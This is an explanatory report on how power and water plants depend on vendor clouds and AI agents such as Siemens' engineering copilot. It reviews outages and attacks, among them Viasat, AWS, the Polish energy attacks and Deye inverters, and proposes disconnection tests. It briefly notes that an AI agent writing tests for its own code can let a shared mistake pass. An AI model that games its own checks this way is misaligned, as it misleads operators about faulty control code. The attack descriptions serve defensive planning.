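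Siemens' AI for engineers shows how quickly a product can move from advising to acting. Engineers use the company's TIA Portal software to program PLCs, design operator screens and configure motors. According to an update note in Devicebase's *Minimize development time by obtaining S7-code suggestions* (2025), Siemens had a chatbot by February 2025 that linked TIA Portal to the customer's own account with Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosting service for OpenAI's models. The chatbot answered questions and suggested code.

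Antomatix's *Siemens engineering Copilot*, a third-party summary of the manual, describes a version of the copilot in which the customer sets up the model in Azure and enters the model's name and password in the copilot. An engineer asks for a block of code, reviews the result, pastes it into TIA Portal, compiles it and downloads it to the PLC. The copilot needs a stable internet connection and may not show network errors immediately. Customers can keep chat logs, which help trace where a line of code came from.

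By November 2025 Siemens was describing a copilot that could generate and modify parts of a project itself. Users could enable or disable its capabilities, according to ManufacturingTomorrow's *Siemens showcases the future of autonomous production at SPS 2025* (2025). Siemens also sold a preview edition as a managed service, supplying the AI service and limiting each licence to 600 chat requests a month. Customers of the managed service don't have to set up a model, but Siemens chooses which model they use.

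In April 2026 Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent, which appears to be the copilot's successor, since the copilot's old product page now leads to it. According to Siemens' *Eigen Engineering Agent*, the agent can write and adapt PLC code, change the properties of many PLC objects at once, set motor drive parameters and configure networks. It works with TIA Portal V19 to V21, according to Siemens' *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026), so engineers don't need the newest release to use it.

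The agent checks and revises its own work before an engineer sees it. Siemens claims the agent completes workflows two to five times faster than people do, with "up to 80 percent higher solution quality". The company doesn't explain how it measured quality or what it compared the agent with, so the quality figure is close to meaningless. It says more than 100 companies in 19 countries took part in the pilot. By June, it was giving the same figures for companies that "are using" the agent, and these may well be the same companies.

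An AI agent can write the tests for its own code, so if it misunderstands what a pump should do, the same mistake could end up in both and the code would pass. An operator can guard against this by having someone write the acceptance tests from the process requirements without seeing the agent's code. CISA recommends trying the AI first on test infrastructure, then on realistic non-production systems with real hardware, and only then in production.

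Human review is also a weaker safeguard if the reviewer can't read the code. Antomatix reports that Siemens' manual for the early copilot makes users responsible for checking its output. Yet *Engineering Copilot TIA @AIKO Webinar* (Isoketo, 2026), a set of Siemens slides, promotes code generation with the line "No need to be proficient in SCL", the programming language used. Both positions make commercial sense, but a plant whose engineers aren't proficient in SCL will have trouble checking the code as the manual requires.

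Isoketo also says that Siemens processes customers' input in the cloud and doesn't keep it there. Customers can't easily verify this vendor claim, and even if it is true, some project information has to leave the site. CISA tells operators to prioritize protecting engineering data, such as logic diagrams and descriptions of operating sequences, because attackers want it and it keeps its value for years.

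If the agent or its connection fails, the PLCs should keep running the code they already have. Engineers can go back to writing code by hand, and can restore an earlier version of the project if they saved one. The plant depends on the agent for future changes, which is much less urgent than depending on it to run a pump. This dependence grows, though, if the people who could make those changes without the agent retire.

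A fallback can count as AI-free even if an AI agent wrote its ladder logic. But if the same agent also wrote the main controller's code, both may contain the same mistake, so someone at the plant has to be able to read the fallback's logic.

Vendors keep adding abilities to agents like this after the purchase. On 17 June, Siemens announced two more for Eigen and included both in the standard subscription at no extra cost (Motion and Mechatronics, 2026). Customers will mostly welcome this, but it means no new purchase order prompts the operator's security team to review again what the software can change.

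### What the 2025 guidance tells operators to demand

CISA and its partner agencies suggest that operators use their contracts to regain some of this control. Vendors should give explicit details of a product's AI features and how the AI is embedded, supply a software bill of materials (a list of its components), and disclose where the models come from and who hosts them. A data policy should state where operational data goes, how the vendor stores it and whether the vendor may train models on it.

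The guidance also says that, after the sale, a vendor should tell its customers about any signs it finds that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, in addition to reporting ordinary security flaws. Operators should ask whether the product can run on their premises or without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. The contract should also let the operator switch AI features off. Separate provisions cover failsafes for when the AI stops working.

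These recommendations are not legally binding, so a vendor can refuse all of them and a customer can still buy the product. A large utility may have enough buying power to insist on them, but a small water company that accepts a vendor's standard subscription terms probably doesn't. The companies the agencies name as contributors include BP and several network and security firms, but none of the control-system vendors discussed here.

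The products above meet these demands unevenly. Emerson discloses that its advisor's models run on a server that Emerson supplies for the customer's site. Siemens doesn't say in its launch announcement for Eigen where the agent's model runs, but it did tell users of the earlier copilot that they could disable individual capabilities. Emerson's product page for the advisor and the Eigen announcement contain no promise to warn customers about faulty AI behaviour, although a contract could include one.

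The list includes a request for notice when a vendor discovers that its AI may behave badly, but not when the vendor replaces a model with one it considers better. Elsewhere, CISA tells operators to set safe operating bounds that can detect harmful model changes, which makes the customer responsible for noticing them.

### An overnight update at the example plant

Suppose the 200 MW example plant has a 50 MW battery that holds 100 MWh. The operator has promised the grid 50 MW for two hours from 18:00, which will use the full 100 MWh. The supplier of the plant's SCADA software also runs a forecasting model on its own servers. Each morning the model predicts how much surplus solar energy the plant will have to charge the battery. The SCADA system then follows a fixed rule that limits morning sales of stored energy to the amount the predicted surplus can replace by evening.

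On Monday the battery starts full and the model predicts 60 MWh of spare solar energy. The SCADA system signals the plant controller to discharge the battery at 30 MW from 07:00 to 09:00, which sells 60 MWh and leaves 40 MWh. The spare solar energy comes to 60 MWh as predicted, and the battery is full again by 18:00.

That night the vendor replaces the model. The new one is more accurate on average across all the vendor's customers, but it is too optimistic about this valley, where fog often lingers. Tuesday's weather is the same as Monday's, and the battery is full again by morning, but the new model predicts 90 MWh. The battery discharges at 45 MW for two hours and keeps only 10 MWh. The sun again supplies 60 MWh, so the battery has 70 MWh at 18:00 and runs out at 19:24, 36 minutes early. (The example ignores charging losses.)

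On Wednesday an engineer checks the software at the plant. She compares the version numbers of the plant controller, inverters and router with the approved list, then compares their files with saved digital fingerprints, which would reveal even a small change. Everything matches because the update changed nothing at the plant. The SCADA software in the operator's rented cloud also matches, because the model runs on the vendor's computers and sends the SCADA software only its predictions.

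The commands also look normal. Both 30 MW and 45 MW are within the battery's limit, and the commands come from the usual system through the usual login, so no alarm goes off. Any check that covers only the operator's own computers would miss the software change.

She would have a better chance with a log that compared the model's predictions with the energy that arrived. CISA recommends recording the inputs and outputs of AI components and listing any other components that rely on them, such as the battery schedule here. Tuesday's error of 30 MWh would stand out in such a log. It wouldn't prove that the model had changed, since forecasts are sometimes wrong, and it might take several days to tell a worse model from a run of bad weather. If the vendor agreed to attach a version number to each forecast, she could see immediately whether the model had changed.

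Reversing the update is harder than finding it. The operator never had a copy of the old model and must ask the vendor to restore it, but the vendor may not want to maintain two models for one customer with local fog. Meanwhile, the operator could return to a fixed timetable or a simple statistical forecast, if it still has one. Other plants that use the model may also be short that evening. If it made the same error at 50 similar plants, the grid would be missing 1,500 MWh.

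A fixed limit in the plant controller would have prevented the shortfall even if nobody had noticed the update. If the controller keeps the battery from falling below 40 MWh in the morning, the plant sells at most 60 MWh, whatever the forecast, and Tuesday ends like Monday. The vendor must not be able to change the limit, or another update could remove it. The limit also costs money on days when the new model is right. With 90 MWh of spare solar energy, the battery would fill up early, and the plant would have sold 30 MWh less that morning than it safely could have.

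## What happened when a vendor's cloud or remote link failed or was misused?

Since 2022, several operators have lost an outside service or had an intruder use one against them. When a remote link fails, equipment continues with the instructions it already has, and local control can keep it running until the connection returns. Someone who misuses the link can send harmful instructions through a channel the equipment normally accepts, and local control usually can't tell them from ordinary ones.

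### 5,800 turbines without a satellite link

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the German turbine maker Enercon lost its satellite connection to 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe. Together they had a capacity of 11 GW, according to Euronews' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022). Enercon's service department used the connection to monitor the turbines and reset them after a fault.

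The turbines kept generating. In its first statement, which Evwind reprinted, Enercon said they would run in automatic mode until it had solved the problem. SCADA monitoring had stopped, so the company asked owners to report faults themselves and to warn the firms that marketed their electricity. Turbines that needed a reset had to wait for a service team. Enercon didn't say how many turbines waited, either in that statement or in a later one from April, so the lost output is unknown.

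Grid operators had their own connections to the turbines and could still reduce their output. Germany's information security office therefore expected no effect on grid stability, Power Technology reported. At least in this failure, those connections were independent of the link that failed, but grid operators could use them only to turn down healthy turbines, not to reset faulty ones.

Recovery took almost two months. After 26 days Enercon had reconnected 677 wind farms and had 618 left to reconnect, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. By 19 April, 54 days after the attack, it had reconnected 1,217 farms and more than 95% of the turbines, according to the April statement reprinted in AEE's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption*. Technicians had to replace damaged modems at the turbines or install a mobile-network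 connection. Many of the farms had no backup link, which Enercon called a key challenge. It was preparing a retrofit kit for their owners and advised customers to include a backup link in new projects.

The modems had failed because an intruder sent them commands through the network that staff used to manage the service. Viasat, the US company that offers broadband over the satellite, found that the intruder had entered this network by exploiting a misconfigured VPN appliance, a gateway for encrypted remote access. The "legitimate, targeted management commands" went to a large number of modems at once and overwrote data in their memory, after which they could no longer connect. A factory update would have repaired them, but Viasat and its supplier Skylogic shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was faster, according to iTnews' *Misconfigured VPN behind destructive Viasat attack*.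 The German government blamed Russia and said the apparent aim was to disrupt Ukrainian communications, according to the Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack* (2022). Enercon called the effect on its turbines collateral damage.

The attacker misused a vendor's remote connection to the modems, while the turbines behind them only lost their own remote connection. That helps explain why such a large failure did so little harm. Experts told Reuters in 2025, in a report carried by TechCentral, that control over just 3 to 4 GW could cause widespread disruption to Europe's electricity supply. Capacity alone is a poor measure of the danger, because Enercon's turbines had about three times that much, but the attack cut them off from commands instead of sending them bad ones.

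### Fourteen hours at Amazon

Amazon's cloud failed on 19 and 20 October 2025 with no attacker involved. The failure began at 23:48 Pacific time in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a timing error in the software that maintains DNS records, which match the name of a service to the addresses of the computers that run it.

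One program writes plans for these records, and three copies of another program, each in a separate group of data centres, apply the plans. That night one copy was running late and replaced a new plan with a much older one. Another copy was meanwhile deleting old plans, including the one just applied. This left the record for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on, with no addresses. The software couldn't repair the record, so engineers did it by hand.

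The three copies, which Amazon describes as redundant and fully independent, shared a dependency because they all wrote to the same record. Having three copies was part of what caused the error.

The engineers restored the DNS information in just over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted about fourteen and a half. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had such a large backlog that it could make no progress, and Amazon had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. Later, a health-check system began taking working equipment out of service because it was testing new servers before their network connections were ready. Engineers stopped these removals by switching off automatic failover.

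Customers' virtual machines that were already running stayed up, so a SCADA system on them would have kept its servers. It could still have failed if it used DynamoDB or another affected service. Starting new machines was much harder, and impossible for much of the night and morning. An operator with a cold standby in that region might have been unable to start it, and a test on an ordinary day would not have revealed this problem.

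For the first hour and a half, some customers also couldn't sign in to the console they use to manage their cloud systems. Some got errors when they tried to sign in to other regions with the root account, which an operator might well be saving for an emergency. They also couldn't open a support case until 2:40.

Amazon lists the services that failed but not the customers affected. One affected customer was AlsoEnergy, which monitors solar plants. According to the company's status messages, reproduced in Pingoru's *Data Ingestion Impacted Due to Outage at Cloud Service Provider* (2025), AlsoEnergy reported the problem at 08:31 UTC on 20 October and declared it resolved 53 hours later, some 40 hours after Amazon's outage ended. It spent most of the extra time clearing a backlog of data. An operator who plans only for the length of the cloud provider's outage may therefore underestimate how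 long the vendor's service will be disrupted.

This was a loss of view. AlsoEnergy didn't say in its messages how many plants were affected or whether customers lost control of any equipment. A plant that only sends readings to such a service should keep generating without it. The backlog suggests that at least some readings survived and arrived late. Late readings are enough for a monthly report, but a dispatcher needs to know what a plant is doing now.

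Such gaps aren't rare. Pingoru's *Is AlsoEnergy down?* (2026) lists eight incidents in twelve months that affected data intake on AlsoEnergy's US service. Pingoru is a third-party log, and most outages of this kind probably harm nobody. ABB (2026), an electrical equipment maker, reported delayed or missing readings from customers' devices on 21 August. It traced the fault to another company's cloud component and fixed it within hours. During the fault, ABB's service might show working devices as disconnected, so staff looking only at that screen couldn't tell whether a device or the cloud had failed.

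ABB also had an outage in its licence-management system on 5 June, which stopped the delivery and activation of some products. Equipment already in service may not have been affected, but an engineer replacing a failed unit that day could have had the new hardware on site and been unable to activate it.

### Wrecked control devices at Polish wind and solar farms

In the attacks of 29 December 2025 on Polish wind and solar farms, the attackers used the equipment's own management functions to wreck it. Every farm had a firewall that doubled as a VPN gateway, so that service staff could connect from outside. CERT Polska found that these gateways were exposed to the internet and let users log in with only a password. The attackers had administrator rights on the gateways and reset them all to factory settings on the day of the attack, which erased much of the evidence.

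Most of the farms used remote terminal units made by Hitachi. The attackers logged in with a default account that had permission to change the firmware, then uploaded a damaged copy. They had overwritten 240 bytes at the point where the processor starts reading, so each unit crashed, restarted and crashed again. Some units could check the digital signature on new firmware, but nobody had turned this feature on. Turning it on might not have helped, because a flaw in the older versions let attackers bypass the check.

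The attackers deleted the files on another manufacturer's units. They also reset the converters that connect serial equipment to the network, changed their passwords and gave them unreachable addresses, which would slow repairs. Some of the computers that ran the local operator screens escaped damage because their administrator passwords differed from the installer's default and the attackers failed to guess them.

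The grid operators lost remote control, but generation continued and the Polish grid stayed stable. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation at the farms, but that losing all 30 at once would not have affected the grid's stability at the time. It doesn't say when the grid operators' connections were restored. Because the attackers had damaged devices inside substations that normally have no staff, someone probably had to visit each substation.

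Attackers also targeted a heat and power plant that day, which supplies almost half a million customers. They tried to spread data-destroying software through its computers, but the plant's endpoint detection software blocked it. An operator that gives up such software to avoid depending on its vendor also loses this protection.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska points to a group with links to Russia's FSB security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute the attacks to a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026). For a wind farm operator, the default passwords matter more than the attribution, because either group could have used them to get in.

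### From a wind farm into a heating plant

The attackers did stop a physical process at the second heat and power plant, which is smaller and heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs their route, which began at a wind farm that belonged to neither the plant nor the grid operator.

The attackers entered the farm through its VPN gateway and found a cellular router. Substations commonly use such routers as a backup link to the grid operator, and sometimes as the main one. The router's SIM card gave access to the grid operator's private APN. Any device on this network could contact any other, so the attackers searched it and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password. That controller was also connected to the plant's own control network.

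The attackers spent a week exploring the plant's network. On the morning of 29 December they put several Siemens PLCs into stop mode and set a password that kept staff from restarting or reprogramming them. The steam turbine and the system that prepares water for the plant's processes shut down.

Staff began recovering at about 7:30, roughly half an hour after the trouble started. They reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control logic from backups. The plant was down only briefly, though CERT Polska doesn't say how long, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The attackers still had access to the network after the process was restored, until about 10:10, so they could have stopped the controllers again.

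After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, crews could restore much of the power by operating equipment by hand. The staff at the Polish plant needed working controllers, and their fallback was a set of files and people who knew how to load them. A plant with full manual controls can still be in serious trouble if the only copy of its control logic is on a server the attackers have wiped or with a contractor it can't reach.

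A second mobile-network connection would not have been independent protection against these attackers either. They used the kind of link that many substations keep as a backup, and the private network behind it connected companies that had no reason to control each other's equipment. CERT Polska found this configuration to be common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere. It recommends blocking connections between devices on such networks. An operator that can't check or influence the network's configuration should trust the network no more than the internet.

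### Deye's authorisation check

In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese manufacturer Deye stopped working in some American homes and displayed a message telling the owners to contact their dealer. Deye also makes the hardware and software in inverters sold under the US brand Sol-Ark. heise online's *Photovoltaics* gives both companies' accounts.

Deye said that only "a few inverters", all in the United States, had displayed the message, and denied controlling them remotely. It said the inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and display the message automatically if the check fails. Deye's distribution contracts prohibit selling models in the United States that lack the US safety certification, and the company said the check was there to prevent unsafe use. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and that the inverters were Deye-branded units that others had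 sold without permission.

Deye's denial does not answer the owners' main complaint. Even if nobody at Deye triggered a shutdown that day, the company had built in a check that let it decide where the inverters were allowed to run, and heise online reports that inverters stopped working.

Other, weaker evidence suggests that the shutdown involved a commercial dispute and had wider effects. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a blog post, dates the shutdown to 15 November and connects it to Sol-Ark's exclusive US sales rights. It also repeats reports from Canada, Puerto Rico, Panama and Costa Rica, which conflict with Deye's claim that only the United States was affected. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor with an obvious interest in attracting unhappy customers, issued a joint statement with its partner Luxpowertek on 19 November that mentioned reports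 of disabled inverters among people living off the grid. None of these sources gives a reliable count of affected inverters.

The only recovery time comes from a reader's comment under the BornCity post, in which a homeowner in Costa Rica claimed to have spent 16 days without electricity or water before Deye supplied a code to unlock the inverter. Nobody has verified this. If it is true, there was no local way to override the check, and a house without a grid connection lost its whole supply when the inverter stopped working. Sol-Ark offered owners replacement inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year, but this was a limited and expensive fallback.

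It is also unclear how the shutdown reached the inverters. In BornCity's view, Deye sent it over the internet, and inverters without a connection kept working. If so, unplugging the network cable would have protected the owner. If the rule was already in the firmware, unplugging the cable would have made no difference. If the inverter needs regular approval from a server, unplugging the cable could itself cause a shutdown. Buyers can find out which applies only by asking the manufacturer or leaving an inverter offline for a long time.

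Owners also can't unplug a connection they don't know about. In the 2025 report carried by TechCentral, two unnamed people told Reuters that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters and batteries. They wouldn't identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. The finding is a reason to inspect equipment, but the report describes no case in which anyone used one of the devices.

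### Water systems in Minnesota

A more recent incident affected several city water systems in Minnesota in late July 2026, according to city statements quoted in a blog post by Copia, a software vendor. In Plymouth, it affected equipment with cellular connections at two water towers and several lift stations, which pump sewage uphill. Crews operated the equipment manually until the connections returned. South St. Paul lost some automatic controls and used its contingency procedures to keep water and wastewater services running normally. Braham's water plant was back online on the morning of 27 July, while the state investigated the source of the malware.

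So far, the public evidence doesn't establish a common cause for the trouble in several cities or show whether the attackers used a vendor's access. A common supplier or network would explain why the cities had trouble at the same time, and the cellular equipment in Plymouth resembles the private network in Poland. The case is more useful as evidence about fallbacks. Crews in Plymouth could reach the equipment and knew how to operate it, and a full water tower gives them some time to get there.

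### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was the path lost or misused? | Sites | What stopped | Fallback | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enercon, February 2022 | Lost for the turbines, misused for the modems | 5,800 turbines | Remote monitoring and resets | Automatic mode, site visits, grid operators' own links | More than 95% of turbines in 54 days |
| Deye, November 2024 | Manufacturer's own check, route disputed | No reliable count | The inverters | None known on site | 16 days, by one unverified account |
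| AlsoEnergy, October 2025 | Lost | Unknown | Current data from solar plants | Unknown | 53 hours |
| Polish farms, December 2025 | Misused | At least 30 farms | Grid operators' view and control | Local control, generation continued | Unknown |
| Polish heating plant, December 2025 | Misused | 1 plant | Steam turbine and water treatment | Controller resets and backups of the logic | Short, exact time unknown |
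| Minnesota water systems, July 2026 | Unclear | At least 3 cities | Some connections and automatic controls | Manual operation | By 27 July in Braham, otherwise unknown |

The physical process stopped in the heating plant and the Deye inverters because a command or rule prevented working equipment from running. Enercon's turbines and AlsoEnergy's customers only lost their connection, and there is no sign that this alone stopped a plant. Misuse doesn't always stop the process either. At the Polish farms, attackers destroyed the equipment that passed on commands, but the turbines and solar panels kept running under local control.

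Recovery time depended heavily on where the damage was. Amazon's engineers could repair a central record and then restart central systems, so even a very large outage ended within a day for most customers. The attack on the satellite modems caused damage at thousands of separate sites, which Enercon needed weeks to work through. A harmful command reaches a whole fleet in minutes, but undoing it may require a technician, a vehicle and a spare part for every site. The heating plant recovered faster because it was a single site with staff and backups.

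A plan that provides enough staff to run one plant by hand won't be enough if a vendor's mistake disables 50 plants on the same morning, especially if they all rely on the same maintenance contractor. Spare parts can also run short. Enercon had secured a large supply of modems for its customers, but hundreds of wind farms were still offline after almost four weeks.

### What reported cases leave out

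Six cases are far too few to calculate how often a fallback works, and they aren't a random sample. Managers at the Polish heating plant first assumed that a contractor doing maintenance had caused the interruption by mistake, and they reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. Without them, the interruption might have been recorded as a contractor's mistake and left out of these cases. Confirming the cause took more than three months, partly because resetting the controllers had deleted their logs.

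The public record misses some of the worst cases, because operators must have blamed some stoppages caused by a vendor's cloud or remote link on a worn part or an engineer's mistake. Nobody knows how many. The record also misses many successful fallbacks, since an owner whose plant loses its vendor's cloud for an hour and continues on local control has little reason to tell anyone.

Much of the evidence also comes from companies describing their own failures. Enercon had a reason to stress that its turbines were safe, and Deye had a reason to say that the problem affected only a few inverters. Enercon's account is easier to believe because Germany's security office also expected the grid to remain stable, while Deye's account has no such support.

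Luck and timing also affected the outcomes. Wind turbines in automatic mode can adjust to the wind with little outside help, but a battery still following yesterday's schedule may be empty when the grid needs it. None of these incidents involved a large loss of control when the grid was already short of power.

As far as the published accounts show, no machine-learned model was controlling equipment in any of these cases. The closest comparison is Amazon's DNS software, ordinary automation that made a bad change and couldn't reverse it. Amazon was able to switch the software off worldwide until it could fix the error, because the empty record caused immediate failures and engineers found it within an hour. With a less accurate forecast, like the one that emptied the example plant's battery, the system would still be working properly and sending normal commands, so the operator might never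 report an incident.

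## Can operators still run without the vendor's cloud and AI?

An operator can answer this question for its own plant by disconnecting the outside services in a planned test on a mild day, with staff standing by and the grid operator warned. The test shows what stops and how soon. The plant may lose some output, but usually far less than if the operator first learned this during a real outage.

### Turning the five questions into a test

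Operators can find out whose computers a control path needs by blocking them and seeing what stops, and which network it crosses by unplugging the router. To test whether the path needs a login or licence server, staff have to restart the software while the server is blocked, because software that is already running may not check again for days.

To find out who can change the software, the operator can ask each supplier to send a harmless change, such as a new label on a screen, and note whether it reaches both the main controller and the backup. A disconnection test won't show this. To check whether the right people are available, the operator can run the test with only the staff it would have at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

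The test also needs a pass mark. In *CI Fortify* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate (an intelligence agency) and partners in four other countries advise operators to identify critical customers, such as military sites, and set a target based on their needs, for example a number of megawatts or a daily volume of water. For the 200 MW example plant, suppose the target is to follow a phoned instruction from the grid operator within ten minutes and to deliver the promised 50 MW from the battery at 18:00.

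Suppose the plant controller also has a local screen where a technician can set the plant's output. The operator first cuts the links to the inverter manufacturer and the forecasting service, then the link to its own cloud, then the link to the login service, without restoring any of them. The plant and the results below are invented.

| Cut so far | After an hour | After a day | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|
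| Vendor links | Everything except the manufacturer's access | Everything except the forecast | The same, if the inverters don't need regular authorisation |
| Vendor links and cloud | The plant follows its last order, unseen by the dispatcher | A technician sets the output at the local screen | The same, if the operator can staff the site |
| Vendor links, cloud and login service | A technician who has already signed in can carry on | Only the breaker, by hand | Only the breaker, by hand |

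Losing the vendor links has little effect at first. The next morning, no forecast of surplus solar energy arrives, and the effect depends on how the SCADA software handles the missing value. If it assumes zero, the battery sells nothing that morning and is full by evening. If it reuses the last forecast, the battery could run short on a foggy day. An operator should record which the software does, because the vendor's manual may not mention it.

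When the cloud is also unavailable, the plant controller keeps limiting output to 120 MW, the last limit it received. The battery's evening command never arrives, so the battery stays full and idle at 18:00 unless the controller has its own schedule. A technician can drive out and start it from the local screen, but if the drive takes an hour, the plant fails the ten-minute test. Staffing the site for a month is harder, because covering one post for all 168 hours of a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each.

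The last cut exposes a mistake in the design. The local screen, which looked like an independent path, checks passwords with the same cloud login service as the dispatcher's software. The technician who signed in on Monday can keep working until her session expires, but her replacement on Tuesday can't sign in. The plant can now stop safely but can't run as instructed.

A local emergency account, with its password kept in a sealed envelope on site, would fix this cheaply. The NCSC says any attempt to use such a "break-glass" account should trigger the security team's most serious alarm. During a disconnection, that alarm may not get out of the plant, so the technician should also phone the security team.

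Cutting services in sequence helps staff see which one caused a problem, but the operator should also test the loss of each service separately. Losing only the login service while the cloud still runs, for instance, would eventually lock the dispatcher out of a working system. A final test should cut everything at once. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolating only some vital systems may not reveal every dependency. US operators also have to plan for losing everything at once, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, which lists vendor support, remote monitoring, cloud-hosted tools and business networks as services that may all be unavailable.

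### Testing a month without waiting a month

Official guidance asks operators to plan for isolation that could last months, though few would disconnect a working plant for even one month as a test. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) asks operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. In May 2026, CISA asked American operators to plan for "weeks to months" of isolation, Cybersecurity Dive reported, and to assume that intruders already have some access to the control network.

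Fixing the effects of a security incident can take more than a month. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports a survey of 330 industrial security professionals for the SANS Institute, a training organisation. About 22% had suffered a security incident in the past year, and 19% of those incidents took that long to remediate. That is only about 14 incidents if each organisation had one, and the plants may have kept their outside connections throughout.

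Some failures appear only after weeks without the cloud, because they depend on a date. Many devices identify each other with digital certificates, which expire. If the service that renews them is in the cloud, two working devices may eventually be unable to communicate. Software licences can lapse in the same way. A device whose clock has drifted far enough can also reject a certificate that is still valid.

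Staff can find many of these dates without disconnecting anything by listing every licence and certificate with its expiry date and the server that renews it. They can also copy the SCADA server onto a spare machine with no network connection, move its clock forward 90 days and restart it. This won't catch everything, because some licences lock when they detect a changed clock, and changing a clock at the plant doesn't affect rules on the vendor's server. In those cases, the operator needs a written answer from the vendor and preferably a long test on one spare device.

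The Australian Signals Directorate lists other services that control systems often share with the rest of a company, including network switches, storage, backup systems, time servers, the directories that match names to addresses, and hypervisors, which run several virtual machines on one physical computer. A backup SCADA server may therefore stop along with the main one, even if it runs on a different virtual machine. The document system can also matter if it holds the only copies of the plant's firmware and configuration files.

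Isolation doesn't help if an intruder has already damaged the equipment, so the test should include a rebuild. A technician takes a blank spare controller into a room without internet and tries to make it work using only the operator's own copies of the firmware, control logic, configuration, passwords, any licence file and the engineering software that loads them. She also needs a computer that can run that software. If she has to download a driver or phone the vendor for an activation code, the rebuild has failed. The June 2026 outage in ABB's licence system could have stopped an engineer at this step.

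The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping tested, known-good backups offline and spare equipment within quick reach. It accepts that the rebuilt system may do less than the normal one and rely on manual work. The example plant could still meet the target with a controller that can limit output and run the battery on a timetable but can't divide power efficiently among the inverters.

In its 2026 advice, the Australian Signals Directorate expects operators to compete for vendors, incident responders and supplies such as fuel during a widespread crisis, and tells them to verify any promise of priority support.

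### What a shared dependency costs

A small calculation shows why the login service in the example matters so much. Suppose, for illustration, that the normal path is down 0.1% of the time and the fallback 1% of the time. The normal path is then down for about 526 of the 525,600 minutes in a year.

If the two paths are independent, the fallback is also down for 1% of those 526 minutes:

0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or about 5 minutes a year.

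Now suppose that a tenth of the normal path's failures also disable the fallback, and that all failures last equally long. During that tenth, or about 53 minutes, the operator has neither path. During the other 473 minutes the fallback still has its ordinary 1% chance of being down, which adds about 5 minutes:

0.1% × (10% + 90% × 1%) = 0.0109%, or about 57 minutes a year.

The shared dependency makes the combined downtime eleven times longer and changes where an operator should spend money. Making the fallback ten times more reliable, so that it is down only 0.1% of the time, reduces the total from 57 minutes to 53. Halving the share of failures that hit both paths reduces it to 31 minutes. Adding a local account to a screen could therefore reduce downtime more than buying a second set of expensive servers.

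The calculation also depends on how quickly staff notice that the fallback has broken. Suppose it fails silently once every ten years and staff discover this only at the next test. With a yearly test, the fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the fallback is unavailable 5% of the time. A monthly test reduces this to 0.4%. To reach the 1% assumed above, the operator would have to test about every ten weeks, even if repairs took no time.

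An annual average can also be misleading. Fifty-seven minutes a year could mean a short outage every year or a single outage of nine and a half hours in a decade, and an operator would need to prepare differently for each. The averages are even less useful for planning for an attack, because an attacker can deliberately disable both paths and time it for a cold evening.

Normal paths do fail, though it's hard to say how often. *Multiple incidents impacting NEM SCADA between 2021 and 2023*, by Australia's electricity market operator, AEMO, calls the growing number and impact of SCADA incidents a "significant and unacceptable risk" to power system operations. An operator with good records can replace the 0.1% with its own figure. It's harder to find the share of failures that would also disable the fallback, and the disconnection test is a way to start.

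### Comparing the fallback designs

The designs in the table address different failures, so operators often need more than one.

| Design | Protects against | Main costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous local controllers | Loss of the cloud, the internet or a vendor | Engineers' time to write and test fixed rules | Conditions change and the old instructions no longer suit them |
| Second SCADA system on site | Loss of view and control when the cloud fails | Servers, licences and upkeep of two systems | Shared login, shared bad update or an outdated configuration |
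| One-way data link | Commands entering through a data feed | A data diode and software at both ends | Carries no commands, and a poor installation can lose data |
| Cloud copy used only as backup | Fire or server failure on site | Storage, and regular tests of starting it | The cloud or the internet is down too |
| Hardwired or manual operation | Most software and network failures | Switches, wiring and trained people nearby | Slow, imprecise and short of people when many sites need it |

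Local controllers are the best value at a plant like the example. They are already installed, and with a stored timetable and a fixed limit on the battery, they would keep the plant running through an ordinary evening without a technician. They also need rules for when instructions stop arriving. For example, a controller could keep following the last instruction for an hour, then switch to the timetable, and after three days reduce output to a level the grid operator has agreed to. The vendor must not be able to change these rules or the battery limit.

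A second SCADA system makes more sense for a company with twenty plants, which can't send a technician to each of them. It gives dispatchers a working screen and command buttons, provided the network between the control centre and the plants doesn't depend on the cloud. The usual weakness is that engineers neglect the second system. If they add a battery to the main system but forget to add it to the second, dispatchers won't find out until they switch over. Dispatchers can reduce this risk by running the plants from the second system for one ordinary day each month.

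The data diode differs from the rest of this group because it can prevent a loss of view but not a loss of control. Installing one takes some care because many protocols expect a reply before they send more data, and the diode blocks the reply. The Australian Signals Directorate says a badly deployed diode can harm operations by dropping handshakes, the exchanges that open a connection.

Keeping a backup copy in the cloud suits an operator whose main system is on site. It would add little for the example plant, whose main system is already in a cloud, unless the copy used a different provider and login service. A cloud copy can also fail to start when it is needed, as new virtual machines did for much of Amazon's outage in October 2025.

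Manual operation avoids more shared dependencies than the other designs, but people can do little by hand with some equipment. A person can open a breaker or turn a valve but can't perform the rapid switching inside an inverter, so operating a solar plant manually means choosing how much of it to connect. A water works with large tanks and handwheels is much better suited to manual operation.

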